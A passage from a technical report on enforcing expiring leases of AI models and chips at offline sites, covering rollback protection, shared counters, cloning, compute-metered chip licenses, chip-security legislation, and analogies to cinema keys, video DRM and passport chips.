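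*One-time fuses* are harder to reverse. A fuse is a tiny element inside a chip that firmware can change permanently, so the number of used fuses can only rise. Manufacturers use them to stop devices from accepting old firmware. A chip has far too few fuses to use one every hour, but using one for each 90-day license would take only about 40 in ten years. The software could then reject any license older than the latest one. It would still accept the restored disk in the example, because day 1 and day 89 fall within the same license.

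Rollback protection can also block legitimate repairs, such as a hospital's recovery from a disk failure, because restoring a backup returns the system to an earlier state. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier defences for treating every rollback as malicious, and propose a system that permits rollbacks authorised by a set policy. A simpler precaution for a leased model is to store the lease record separately, so that the hospital can restore its other files without rolling back the lease.

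### Counters shared among machines

In ROTE, a group of machines store numbers for one another, so no single machine needs a hardware counter. When an enclave saves a new state, it sends that state's number to enclaves on the other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it retrieves the latest number from them.

The group needs *n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* that do not respond. For example, tolerating one compromised machine and one unresponsive machine requires four machines. Every update waits for three machines to confirm, and every later query waits for three to answer. Any two sets of three out of four have at least two machines in common. At most one of those is compromised, so at least one honest machine will report the latest number. Compromised machines may also refuse to answer (Decentralized Thoughts, 2023).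 To keep working in that case, *u* must be at least *f*, which brings the total to at least 3*f* + 1.

On a local network, ROTE added only one or two milliseconds to each update. Nimble is about as fast but uses small programs called *endorsers*, which run in TEEs and keep a fingerprint of the latest record in memory. An endorser has no command for going back to an earlier record. Software requesting the latest record sends a nonce and accepts an answer only if a majority of endorsers have signed it together with the nonce.

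Angel and colleagues ran endorsers on three machines in Microsoft's cloud. Requests took less than 3.2 milliseconds when Nimble kept its own data in memory. Saving a new record took about 30 milliseconds when it used a storage service that kept copies in several regions. Nimble can replace its endorsers without losing track of the latest record, which ROTE cannot do. The old endorsers sign a final statement and erase their signing keys, and the new ones check the statement before taking over.

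Later systems make this kind of protection easier to use. *Rollbaccine* (2025) copies disk writes to other machines automatically, so developers do not have to modify their programs. CVM-Store groups changes into periods and updates a trusted counter once per period. A crash can lose at most one period's changes in its safer mode, or two in its faster mode. If each period lasted a few minutes, an owner who exploited such a loss once would gain only a few minutes on a 90-day lease.

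### When one customer owns the whole group

A customer who owns every machine in the group can switch them all off and restore them together. Matetic and colleagues acknowledge that resetting the whole group to its initial state defeats ROTE. Decentralized Thoughts also warns of a slightly stronger attacker who can save copies along the way and restore those instead. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) describes a system that survives the rollback of any number of machines without special hardware, as long as rollbacks do not happen too often, but a customer who owns the machines decides how often they happen.

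Nimble resists the reuse of old saved states better because its endorsers never save their state to disk, so nobody can restore them from an old copy. If a majority of them lose power, Nimble stops answering until someone approves a new group of endorsers, which has a different identity from the old one.

Angel and colleagues leave this approval to the customer, because they designed Nimble to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company. With a leased model, the customer is the potential attacker, so the developer would have to give the approval. The developer could enforce this by naming the group's identity in the license, so that the software rejects answers from any other group. A power failure across the whole site would then stop the model until the developer responded. Nimble also doesn't try to withstand physical attacks, which this customer is well placed to attempt.

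Shared counters can therefore prevent rollback at a site with one owner if they keep all their state in protected memory that is erased when the power fails. A single machine could do the same by keeping its key and deadline only in protected memory. The main benefit of using a group of machines is that the model can restart after one fails, without waiting for the developer.

### One license, two copies

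*Cloning* means running two copies of the software on one license at the same time. If any machine could use a license, a customer could install the model on ten servers and pay for one. The issuer can prevent this by including the requesting chip's identity and nonce in each license. Sealing also helps, because a file sealed on one chip is useless on another.

Copies on the same machine are harder to prevent. SGX lets the owner start the same enclave as many times as the machine has room for, and all the copies can read the same sealed files. If the issuer gives one copy a secret and that copy seals it to disk, the others can read it too. Intel acknowledges that there is no mechanism for telling the copies apart.

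Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters and were safe from rollback. A counter can show that a saved record is out of date, but two copies running at once can each produce a valid record, and the owner can choose between them at the next restart.

If a lease only limits time, a second copy on the same server gains the owner little, since both copies share the hardware and expire together. Cloning matters more if the license limits the amount of work, because two copies of a license for 10,000 requests could each answer 10,000.

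Proof of Luck, one of the applications in the study, blocks clones by reserving every counter on the machine when it starts, which leaves none for other programs. Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, which detects clones through the processor's *cache*, a small store of recently used data. Copies of the same program fill the same part of the cache and push out each other's data, and each copy can measure the resulting delays.

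*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) presents Keyfort, a system for small connected devices whose firmware checks for clones and old software whenever an enclave starts. Keyfort also puts a monotonic counter in saved records, which adds less than 2% to the time it takes to save even a very small one.

### Memory on site or permission at every start

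SCONE, the software on which Hartono and colleagues built CRISP, can check saved files at startup in two ways. A program can get the fingerprint of its latest files from a remote server, but contacting the server for every change is slow. Reading the fingerprint from a local file is faster, but the owner can roll that file back with the rest of the disk. Similarly, the developer of a leased model must either store the state of the lease on site in a way the owner cannot reverse, or require the software to get new permission every time it starts.

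Requiring permission at every start is the simpler design, because the owner then has no saved lease to restore. A connected site can get permission with a few messages, but an air-gapped site needs a courier for each restart. If the round trip takes three days and the server restarts four times a year because of power cuts or firmware updates, the customer can't use the model for 12 days a year.

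The developer could deliver single-use restart permits in advance, but the machine would have to record which ones it had used. The owner could also restore an older copy of that record and reuse the permits, unless the site had a counter he could not reset.

The model can restart soon after a power cut if the site has tamper-proof memory and the machine has a trusted source of the date. The memory could be a separate TPM chip or a sealed device from the developer, perhaps the same one that supplies the time. The developer then has to trust that the owner, who may keep the device for years, cannot break into it. If the device fails, the model is unavailable until a replacement arrives.

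As with the rule for failed renewals, the choice depends on how much harm extra use of the model could do. If a few extra months of use would do little harm, a developer might accept the risk of relying on memory on site. For a dangerous model, the developer should require permission at every start, and the customer should invest in backup power.

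## Can a lease be measured in computation instead of time?

A lease can expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set time. *Offline licensing*, a proposal for controlling AI chips, works this way. The chip accepts a signed allowance of computation, counts it down as it runs, and halts when the count reaches zero. The count doesn't depend on the date, so an owner can't extend the lease by freezing the clock.

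Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed the idea in January 2024, as did Kulp and colleagues at RAND, to help enforce US export controls on AI chips. A smuggled chip would stop working once its license ran out, and the government would not issue another. In these proposals, a regulator would issue the licenses rather than the developer of a model.

A lease measured in computation needs a license, a meter and a way to slow or stop the chip, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, electricity or the ticks of the chip's clock. Modern AI chips already count many of these to help programmers find faults, but the user can reset those counters, so a licensing scheme needs counters that the user cannot alter.

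### A license for 10^15 clock cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might deliver to existing chips as a firmware update. It counts *clock cycles*, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can count them, and their count closely approximates the time a chip spends in use.

Each license is a small signed file that gives the identity of one chip, a license number and a number of cycles. The chip handles it as follows:

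1. At startup, the chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware and that nobody has put back an older version without the licensing rules.
2. It searches its permanent memory for a usable license. The license must name this chip, carry a higher number than any license used before, grant a sensible allowance and have a valid signature from the regulator.
3. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
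4. If it finds one, it records the license number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie's sample license grants 10^15 cycles. He does not give a clock speed, but at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second the license would last 10^15 ÷ (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or 7.7 days. At 2 billion it would last 5.8 days. Halving the chip's speed would double the life of the license, but the chip would do half as much work each day.

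The meter's remaining balance is lost when the power goes off. If the power fails two days into the sample license, an honest customer loses the other 5.7 days. Saving the balance would prevent this, but the owner could then roll the saved record back to an earlier balance. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the balance about once an hour and adding a capacitor, which would store just enough charge to keep the chip running while it saves the final count after a power failure.

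The list of used license numbers has to survive power cuts too. Petrie suggests recording it in one-time fuses, which the owner cannot reset, but he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per license, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept 100 sample licenses, enough for about two years of continuous running. Each restart also uses a fuse, because the chip has to start a new license. Even without restarts, each license would have to cover at least 18 days for 100 fuses to last five years, and the regulator would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

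For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie proposes a version that keeps no record of past licenses. At every startup, the chip sends the regulator a nonce and waits for a signed reply. An air-gapped site would therefore need a courier to carry these messages after every power cut.

Petrie estimated that a chip company could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He inferred from a product brief that NVIDIA's H100 already had the necessary security features, though he could not tell how much secure memory was free.

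### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

A firmware lock has a few critical points, and an attacker who defeats one of them may unlock the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposed building thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*, into future chips. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. If a block has no allowance, its operation stops working and the chip produces wrong results. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

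Each block powers on with an allowance of zero. It generates a 128-bit nonce from electrical noise and waits for a license signed for that nonce. It checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit, adds the license's allowance to its own, and subtracts one for each operation it performs. The block stores no secret, so an attacker who reads its contents learns nothing useful. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier license at about one in 10^25, even after trillions of licenses.

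The signature-checking circuit takes up most of each block and needs about 9,000 logic gates. Assuming four transistors per gate and rounding up, Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, and he expects them to take up about the same share of the chip's area.

The nonces are a bigger problem for an isolated site because they have to leave it. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at roughly 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that this may worry the operators of air-gapped data centres. A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so 10 kilobytes is about right for a chip with somewhat under 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes, and a server with eight chips would send about 1.3 megabytes at every renewal. A security officer cannot tell by inspecting this data whether it contains secrets,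 because encrypted secrets look the same as random numbers, and even 10 kilobytes could hold about 300 encryption keys.

Petrie also describes a block that needs no random numbers. It forms each nonce from its own identity and a count of the licenses it has used, and it records the count by permanently changing one bit of *antifuse* memory for each license. Five years of daily licenses would need about 1,825 bits, which he rounds up to 2,000. The issuer could work out the nonces in advance, so the site would not have to send anything out. However, writing to antifuses takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an owner who cut off that voltage might stop the count from rising and reuse the same license.

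### Stopping a model instead of a chip

Halting a chip stops everything the customer runs on it, including other developers' models and work unrelated to AI. It leaves the weights intact, so a customer who can read them can move them to a chip that needs no license. Under a model lease, the protected software erases only that model's key, so the customer can keep using the hardware for other things, but the lease cannot disable a copy of the weights that has already been stolen. A regulator who could halt every suitable chip would still have some control over a stolen model, because the thief would need one of those chips to run it.

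Different people also control the two kinds of lease. Petrie argues that chip manufacturers should not decide who gets a license, because fear of bad publicity might keep them from refusing one. A model's developer has a direct interest in how customers use that model, but little claim to the power to shut down a hospital's other computing.

Some proposals fall between the two. Petrie mentions, as future work, licenses that would let a chip compute only with particular model weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes *model locking*, in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and only an outside body can supply the key for releasing the model. Model locking controls when a model first leaves the laboratory but doesn't limit later use, and the paper recommends combining it with controls such as usage-based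 licenses.

A developer that only wants to lease one model does not need new chips. The software in the TEE can count requests or *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Tokens are the better unit because a customer with a limited number of requests could put many questions into each one. The software should count both input and output tokens.

Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 requests a day and each uses 1,500 tokens, counting both question and answer. It uses 3 million tokens a day, so an allowance of 270 million would last 90 days. The software could deduct tokens in advance in blocks of 100,000, as a time lease can do with hours. The whole allowance would then need 2,700 saves, well within the lifetime of the counter in a security chip. The balance needs the same protection against rollback as any other lease record.

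### How the two measures fail

Take a machine that could process 30 million tokens a day, ten times what the hospital normally uses. Its owner can do different things with a lease of 90 days and a lease of 270 million tokens:

| What the owner does | 90-day lease | 270-million-token lease |
|---|---|---|
| Slows or freezes the clock | Runs the model for longer | Gains nothing |
| Runs the machine at full capacity | Gets 2.7 billion tokens | Runs out after 9 days |
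| Switches the machine off for two years | Loses the lease, if the clock keeps running | Keeps the whole balance |
| Restores an old saved record | Regains time, unless a counter exposes it | Regains tokens, unless a counter exposes it |
| Runs two copies on one server | Gains little | Gets up to twice the tokens |

If the developer refuses to renew a token lease, it knows how much more work the model can do, but not when the model will do it. The owner could use the 270 million tokens in nine days or spread them over nine years, so there is no limit on how long revocation can take.

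That may not matter if the developer is worried about money, because a customer who stretches a paid allowance over several years has taken nothing extra. It matters much more if the model is dangerous. An allowance of 270 million tokens is enough for 180,000 of the hospital's requests, and someone planning an attack might need only a small part of it. A smaller allowance would reduce the danger but require more frequent renewals.

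A work limit is also harder on a customer whose needs change. Suppose the hospital's full allowance lasts 90 days at normal use and is restored at each weekly renewal. Its outage tolerance is then 90 − 7 = 83 days. If an epidemic doubles its use, the allowance lasts 45 days and the tolerance falls to 38. With a time lease, heavier use would not reduce the tolerance.

The developer can set both a time limit and a token limit, and let the lease end when either runs out. A customer who froze the clock would then get no more than 270 million tokens, and one who ran the machine at full capacity would use them up in nine days. This is clearly better than a time lease alone against a customer who controls the clock. It would limit use even in the worst case from the earlier comparison of clocks, where repeated power cuts kept a lease from ever expiring. The lease on a machine in storage would still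 not expire unless the clock kept running there.

### Stockpiled licenses

A license for a set amount of computation does not expire if it goes unused. The owner of a chip that follows Petrie's firmware design could save 12 of the sample licenses and, once the regulator stopped issuing them, use them to run the chip for another 92 days, starting immediately or ten years later.

Petrie recognises the problem and suggests that the regulator demand proof of use. Before getting more licenses, a chip would have to produce an attestation report showing that it had used the previous ones. The owner could then hold back only one batch at a time. But an air-gapped customer will want large batches to avoid sending a courier every week, and each batch is itself a stockpile. Petrie leaves the batch size to the regulator, who has to weigh the burden on customers against the need to stop chips in an emergency.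 A developer setting the length of a lease faces a similar trade-off.

Random nonces do more to limit the stockpiling of licenses. In the design with thousands of blocks, nobody can issue a license until a block has produced a nonce, and the block loses that nonce when the power goes off, so an unused license becomes worthless at the next power cut. The owner could still build up a reserve inside the chip, because each license adds to the block's remaining allowance. If the issuer signed a license every day for an idle chip, the chip would hold a hundred days' allowance after a hundred days, as long as the power stayed on. The issuer could prevent this by having each license replace the old balance, as in the renewal exchange described earlier. The version that counts licenses instead of generating random numbers doesn't stop the owner from stockpiling unused licenses, since the issuer can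 sign months of them in advance.

O'Gara and colleagues propose putting a real-time clock inside the chip and giving each license a date after which the chip could no longer activate it. The clock would need a battery in a sealed enclosure to keep running during restarts, shipping and storage, and the chip could erase its keys if somebody removed the battery. This would stop the owner from saving licenses for years, but it would require a trusted clock, which offline licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

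However, the clock would not need to be very accurate. If it ran at two-thirds speed, a saved license would stay usable only 50% longer than intended, and the work limit would still cap how much the owner could do with it before it expired.

### Attacks on the meter

A lease measured in computation gives the owner a reason to attack the meter instead of the clock. Petrie concedes that his firmware design is open to physical attack. An owner might interfere with the wires that carry the count, find a way to use the chip without the check, or disable the mechanism that halts the chip. Comparing several meters would make tampering harder, and the chip could discard its remaining allowance if they disagreed. Firmware bugs are another danger, because if the manufacturer signs a flawed version, owners can exploit the flaw indefinitely by never installing a later one.

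Petrie is somewhat reassured by how hard it would be for a smuggler to repeat delicate work on the thousands of chips needed to train a large model. This is less reassuring for a model lease, because a customer who wants to keep one model may need to defeat only the eight chips in a single server.

The design with thousands of blocks resists physical attack better because an attacker would need thousands of successful attacks to defeat even one chip. An attacker might use a laser or a sudden change in voltage to make a circuit skip a check, or cut and rejoin its wiring with a focused beam of ions. Petrie argues that most such beams are too coarse for the smallest modern circuits, and that placing the security circuits right next to the ones they control would make each cut risky. These arguments are based on a design on paper, and nobody has yet attacked a real chip of this kind.

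Thousands of identical blocks could also share one mistake, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. One design uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in a block and gives the issuer a copy. For each license, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the issuer has to supply the bits stored there. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper has seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. He would know about 25 of the next 50 bits, and guessing the rest would take around 2^25 attempts, or about a year if the block allows one attempt a second.

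The issuer's signing keys are a weak point in every version that uses signatures. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licenses. Destroying every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depended on them, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Customers would have to trust the issuer to protect its keys as well as to renew their licenses.

### Chips and laws by late 2026

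As of early December 2026, no AI chip on sale was publicly known to need a renewable license to keep computing, and no known law required one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviews 20 ways to control AI through hardware and lists built-in off-switches among those that still need research and development. It cites another group's finding that on-chip controls had no working prototypes. It also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

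The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock extra features on Intel's server processors. It shows that customers will accept some locked features in a chip they have bought. Under the RAND proposal, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a valid license would drop to 1% of its normal performance. That would make training a large model impractical, but a customer who already had a dangerous model could still run it, though an answer that used to take ten seconds would take about 17 minutes.

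Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because few countries would want a foreign government to be able to turn off their computers. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

American lawmakers have concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to detect diversion to forbidden destinations. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among methods such as periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said NVIDIA's representatives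 had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft, apparently of the same bill, that avoided mandatory kill switches, barred features that could disable a chip without due process, and left the question of slowing chips for a later study. In November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip-export measures for that bill. Under the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, an exported chip would need a way to show that it had not been diverted, but it could keep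 running without anyone's permission.

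## How have cinemas, video players and passports handled expiry offline?

Cinemas have shown films with expiring keys for years, on servers that need no connection to the studio. Rented films expire on phones and tablets in aeroplane mode, and passport chips reject readers whose permission has expired. To tell the date, a cinema server uses its own sealed clock, a video player often has only a clock the user can change, and a passport chip, which has no clock, estimates the date from the messages it receives.

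### A film key for one server

A distributor sends a cinema the encrypted film and, separately, a *Key Delivery Message* (KDM). SMPTE, the film and television engineers' society, specifies in its standard *ST 430-1* (2023) that a KDM carries the film's decryption keys, the period in which the server may use them, and a list of trusted equipment. According to a manual from the projector maker Barco, the KDM is a small file that usually arrives by email. The distributor encrypts the keys for one server, so a KDM sent to the wrong cinema won't work there.

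The part of the server that opens the KDM is the *media block*, a sealed module that checks the date and decrypts the film. Cinepedia's *Media Block* describes its battery-backed clock as the reference both for the KDM's dates and for the times in the security log. The rules for the clock come from Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI), a consortium of the major Hollywood studios. DCI's *Digital Cinema System Specification v.1.3* requires the following:

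- The manufacturer sets the clock to within one second of the correct time.
- The clock may drift by at most 30 seconds a month.
- Its battery lasts at least five years, and a technician can change it without losing the time.
- The cinema can adjust the clock by at most six minutes either way in a calendar year, and the media block logs every adjustment.
- Once a KDM's end time has passed, the media block deletes the KDM and its keys.

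A cinema can adjust the clock by at most six minutes a year, which is exactly how far it would drift in that time at the maximum permitted rate. This is enough to correct an honest error, but a cinema that set an accurate clock back would get only six extra minutes a year, or twelve if it made one adjustment on 31 December and another on 1 January. The battery also keeps the clock running in storage, unlike a TPM's clock, so a media block that spends two years in a warehouse comes back with nearly the right date.

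With a clock this good, the system doesn't need nonces or counters. If a cinema saved the email and loaded the KDM again a month after the film's run, the media block would reject it because the end date would have passed. Restoring an old disk would fail for the same reason. Once the distributor has the server's certificate, which identifies the media block and contains the public key for encrypting its KDMs, messages only have to travel into the cinema. That would suit an isolated site much better than a renewal exchange that has to start with an outgoing request. However, enforcing expiry depends entirely on the clock, and the distributor gets no fresh evidence of the server's condition before it sends a key.

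Warner Bros.'s *DCP Key generation must be handled as follows* limits a key for a single pre-release screening to at most 7.5 hours on one server. For a general release, the key starts working at 8 a.m. on the day before, which gives the cinema time to discover a faulty key.

A film can still be running when its key expires. Sime (2018), in *Question About KDM's Expiration*, asked other projectionists about a film that started at 9:30 p.m. with a key that ended at 11:59. DCI allows a show that starts within the key's period to run for up to six hours past the end. A film with a 7.5-hour key can therefore still be on screen 13.5 hours after the period begins, if somebody starts it at the last minute and pauses it. Carsten Kurz, who replied to Sime, had tried this on two servers. He had sometimes started a film just before its key expired and paused it so that he could watch it after cleaning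 and restocking. If he had pressed stop instead of pause, he could not have started it again.

Another projectionist in the discussion suggested shifting the server's time slightly. Kurz replied that this would not work, because the media block ignores network time corrections beyond the six minutes allowed each year. Changing the time zone does not help either, since KDMs use universal time. Manufacturers can authorise larger corrections case by case by supplying a code. Any sealed clock probably needs such an exception because clocks fail, but an owner who persuades the manufacturer to issue a code can move the date.

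The media block must watch for intrusion around the clock. If it detects any, it must stop all activity and erase its secret keys, but keep its logs. Under DCI's rules, breaking the connection to the projector makes the system unusable until someone supervises a new installation, but the media block keeps the keys that identify it. Maintenance mistakes can erase the secret keys too. USL's *CMS-2200 Manual*, for one make of media block, warns that the battery also preserves these keys, and that a technician who changes it incorrectly will lose them and leave the unit unusable.

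These rules come from version 1.3 of the specification, published in 2018, but the latest version is 1.5.0. In its May meeting notes, the Inter-Society Digital Cinema Forum, an industry group, highlighted changes since version 1.4.5 to logs, locks and theatre-management software, but none to the clock, the six-hour allowance or the response to tampering (ISDCF (2026)).

### Certificates that stopped the show

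The best-documented failures came from expiry dates that few cinema managers knew existed. Besides the key, a film comes with a signed playlist of the picture and sound files the server should play. The signer's certificate has its own expiry date.

In 2024 one of these certificates expired while films that relied on it were in cinemas. ISDCF's *CPL Signer Certificate Expiry FAQ* (2024) lists the equipment affected, including every GDC server with DCI-compliant firmware and several Sony models. With certain Dolby sound processors, only the immersive soundtrack failed, and the film could often continue with ordinary sound. A certificate used by Deluxe and Disney had expired in June 2023, but the only problems reported then were with Christie servers. Other makes apparently did not check the date. Some machines had therefore enforced the rule for years while others ignored it, and nobody seems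 to have noticed the difference until a certificate expired.

A larger deadline came at the end of November 2025, when certificates expired in older servers made by Doremi, a company that Dolby had bought. An update moved the expiry date to January 2038, but cinemas had to install it before the old certificate expired. Dolby warned customers in a memo, quoted in Creative Tech Orbit's *Y2K-Type Tech Issue Could Impact Many Cinemas in the Coming Weeks*, that servers without the update would "permanently stop functioning and cannot be restored to operation".

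In October 2025 ISDCF (2025) counted more than 55,000 systems of this kind. Dolby had been warning about the deadline for over two years. About 85% of the roughly 3,000 systems whose status was known had the update, though ISDCF doubted that these were typical. If the same share applied to all the systems, more than 8,000 servers were about five weeks away from permanent failure.

Contributors to a projectionists' discussion, *Deluxe is mass emailing a Dolremi certificate expiration reminder*, worried most about places such as an independent cinema 300 miles from the nearest technician, or a university arts centre that maintained its own equipment. In another thread, *Dolby Doremi legacy products cert expiration and year 2024 issue*, one contributor saw a benefit in a separate date bug due to take effect on 1 January 2024. Technicians could repair the bug afterwards, so it would at least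 make neglectful owners call for help before the permanent certificate deadline.

The widespread failures that people feared seem not to have happened. When the forum met six weeks after the deadline, it discussed a flickering picture, missing captions and reversed 3D images, but its notes contain no mention of expired certificates (ISDCF (2026)). Most cinemas had probably updated in time, though a small cinema that could no longer show films might not have had anyone at the meeting to report it.

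An AI deployment has dates like these too, since the chip manufacturer, the license issuer and the supplier of signed time may all use certificates that expire. Any one of these certificates could stop a model whose lease has months left. The developer should list them all and make each outlast the leases that depend on it. It should also ensure that a machine can still accept a renewal after its lease or certificate has expired. Otherwise, a hospital whose renewal arrives by courier a day late might have to replace its server.

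### Video players and the user's clock

Video services use Microsoft's PlayReady and Google's Widevine to control playback on customers' devices. A PlayReady license can have an expiry date, but only a player with a trusted clock may use such a license. Microsoft's *License and Policies* gives the example of a subscriber who pays on the 15th of each month and starts watching on 2 November. The first license expires at midnight at the end of 15 November, and the subscriber gets a new one with each monthly payment.

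Microsoft accepts two designs for a trusted clock, according to its *Trusted Clocks*. A *secure clock* is a tamper-resistant hardware clock that the player sets from an approved time service. Microsoft runs several of these services, according to *Secure Clock Services*, and since PlayReady 4.5 the license server can also supply the time. An *anti-rollback clock* is a cheaper substitute, which Microsoft's *Glossary and Abbreviations* defines as a process that detects whether the user has set the device's clock back.

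A player that can detect its clock moving backwards may still have the wrong date. Suppose it records the time only while it is in use. A user who stops watching at 9 p.m. on Monday can set the clock back to that time before the next session, and can later reset it to the time that session ended, and so on. The player never detects a backward step, so the rental lasts for a set number of hours of viewing, however many weeks those take.

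Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* recommends giving a rental a start date as well as an end date, because this makes clock rollback harder. With only an end date, a user could set the clock back ten years and, if the player didn't detect the change, watch the film for the next ten. If the license runs from 1 to 15 October, the film also won't play when the clock is set to September. To keep watching, the user has to reset the clock at least every two weeks, and each reset gives the player another chance to detect the rollback. A developer can easily add a start date to a model's license.

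Clocks can also lose the time altogether, for instance when a battery runs flat. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* describes an older media system that lets a service set a grace period, in hours, for this case. The device uses the last secure time it recorded as its "best guess" and keeps playing if that guess falls within the grace period. The guess can only be early. For example, a player that lost its clock on the third day of a rental and then spent a month in a drawer would still put the date at day three. The system can also delete or disable a license when somebody sets the clock back, but only if the service requests it.

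Film owners often impose stricter rules by contract. One clause in Law Insider's *Secure Clock Sample Clauses* requires a player that detects clock tampering to disable everything with a time limit, not only the film the user was watching.

Microsoft's *Media Services v3 with Widevine license template overview* lists separate Widevine settings for most parts of a lease. A service can choose whether the device may store the license, how long the license lasts, how long the customer has to start the film and then to finish it, when the player first tries to renew, how often it retries, and how long playback may continue while renewal fails. The Widevine player handles renewals by itself. With PlayReady, the video service has to arrange a new session for each short license, according to Axinom's *License Renewal*.

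In an example from Axinom, which sells licensing services for video, the player requests a renewal after 180 seconds and can continue for another 20 seconds if renewal fails. In lease terms, the revocation delay is 200 seconds and the outage tolerance is 20 seconds. The sample values in Axinom's *License Configuration* allow more time. The player first requests renewal after 300 seconds, then retries every 10 seconds for up to 60 seconds, so it would get about six attempts before playback stopped.

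Settings like these would not work for a traveller watching a film on a flight. For downloaded films, Fora Soft, a video software company, gives a typical rule as 30 days to start watching and 48 hours to finish. A service withdrawing a film just after a customer downloaded it might therefore have to wait 32 days, nearly 14,000 times as long as Axinom's 200 seconds, even though the film and the player could be identical in both cases. The service accepts the longer delay because customers need to watch without a connection and a month's extra use of one film costs it very little.

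### How a passport chip estimates the date

A passport chip cannot keep time between uses because it has no battery and runs on power from the reader's radio signal. But it still has to check dates. Many passports hold fingerprints that only authorised readers may access, and before releasing them the chip requires the reader to present a certificate with a start date and an end date. The certificates form a chain in which the passport's own country authorises an agency, at home or abroad, and the agency authorises individual readers. A reader's authorisation usually lasts only a short time, so that a stolen reader soon becomes useless.

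Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets out how the chip manages this in its technical guideline TR-03110. The chip stores a date, which at first is the date of manufacture. Each time a reader presents its chain of certificates, the chip does the following:

1. It checks the signatures.
2. It rejects an agency's or reader's certificate whose end date is earlier than the stored date.
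3. If a valid certificate has a start date later than the stored date, it moves the stored date forward to that start date.

The third step works because an honest issuer does not issue a certificate before its start date. If a chip receives a genuine certificate that starts on 5 June, the current date must be 5 June or later. But a certificate wrongly dated to start in 2040 would push the stored date to 2040, and the chip would then reject every current reader, since the stored date never moves back. The guideline therefore lets a reader's certificate advance the date only if the certificate comes from an agency that the chip trusts to date certificates correctly.

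As long as issuers are honest, the chip's stored date *D* is a *lower bound* on today's date *T*, meaning that *D* ≤ *T*. The chip rejects a certificate when its end date *E* is earlier than *D*. *E* is then also earlier than *T*, so every certificate the chip rejects for this reason has really expired. But if *D* ≤ *E* < *T*, the chip accepts an expired certificate.

Suppose a passport's owner crosses a border in June 2026, where the newest certificate starts on 5 June, then leaves the passport in a drawer until 2030. A thief then tries to read it with a reader stolen in June 2026, whose certificate expired on 5 July 2026. The chip's stored date is still 5 June 2026, so it releases the fingerprints four years after the certificate expired. The stolen reader can't correct the date, because its certificate can only move the stored date to the certificate's own start. A frequent traveller's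 passport would have received newer certificates by August 2026 and would reject the reader.

The passport's owner has no reason to keep newer certificates from the chip, and if she travels often, the chip's estimate of the date stays close to the truth. But the owner of a leased model has a strong incentive to withhold anything newer, which could freeze the estimate just as it could freeze a revocation list.

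To enforce an expiry date, software must establish that the date has not passed, which requires an upper bound on the current time. An old signed message, even a genuine one, cannot provide that bound because any amount of time may have passed since someone signed it. A time server's reply to a fresh nonce can provide it if the software adds the full time it waited for the reply, as described earlier. The battery-backed clock in a cinema server gives both an upper and a lower bound, to within its permitted error.

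A lower bound on the current time is still useful as a second check. Lease software could record the newest date in any signed license, update or revocation list, and refuse to accept an earlier time from any other source. The record would have to be in memory that the owner cannot roll back. A customer who installed the latest security fix would then also give the software a recent date, which might be past the end of an old lease.

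### The cinema wants next week's film

The designs differ most after a long time without power. Suppose each machine spends two years switched off:

| Machine | What it knows about the date when it restarts |
|---|---|
| Cinema server | The right date, to within about 12 minutes, if the battery has lasted |
| Video player with a secure clock | The right date if the clock kept its power, otherwise nothing until it reaches a time service |
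| Video player with an anti-rollback clock | Whatever the user has set, as long as it is no earlier than the last recorded time |
| Passport chip | A date at least two years too early |
| AI server with only a processor counter | Nothing until it gets a signed date from outside |

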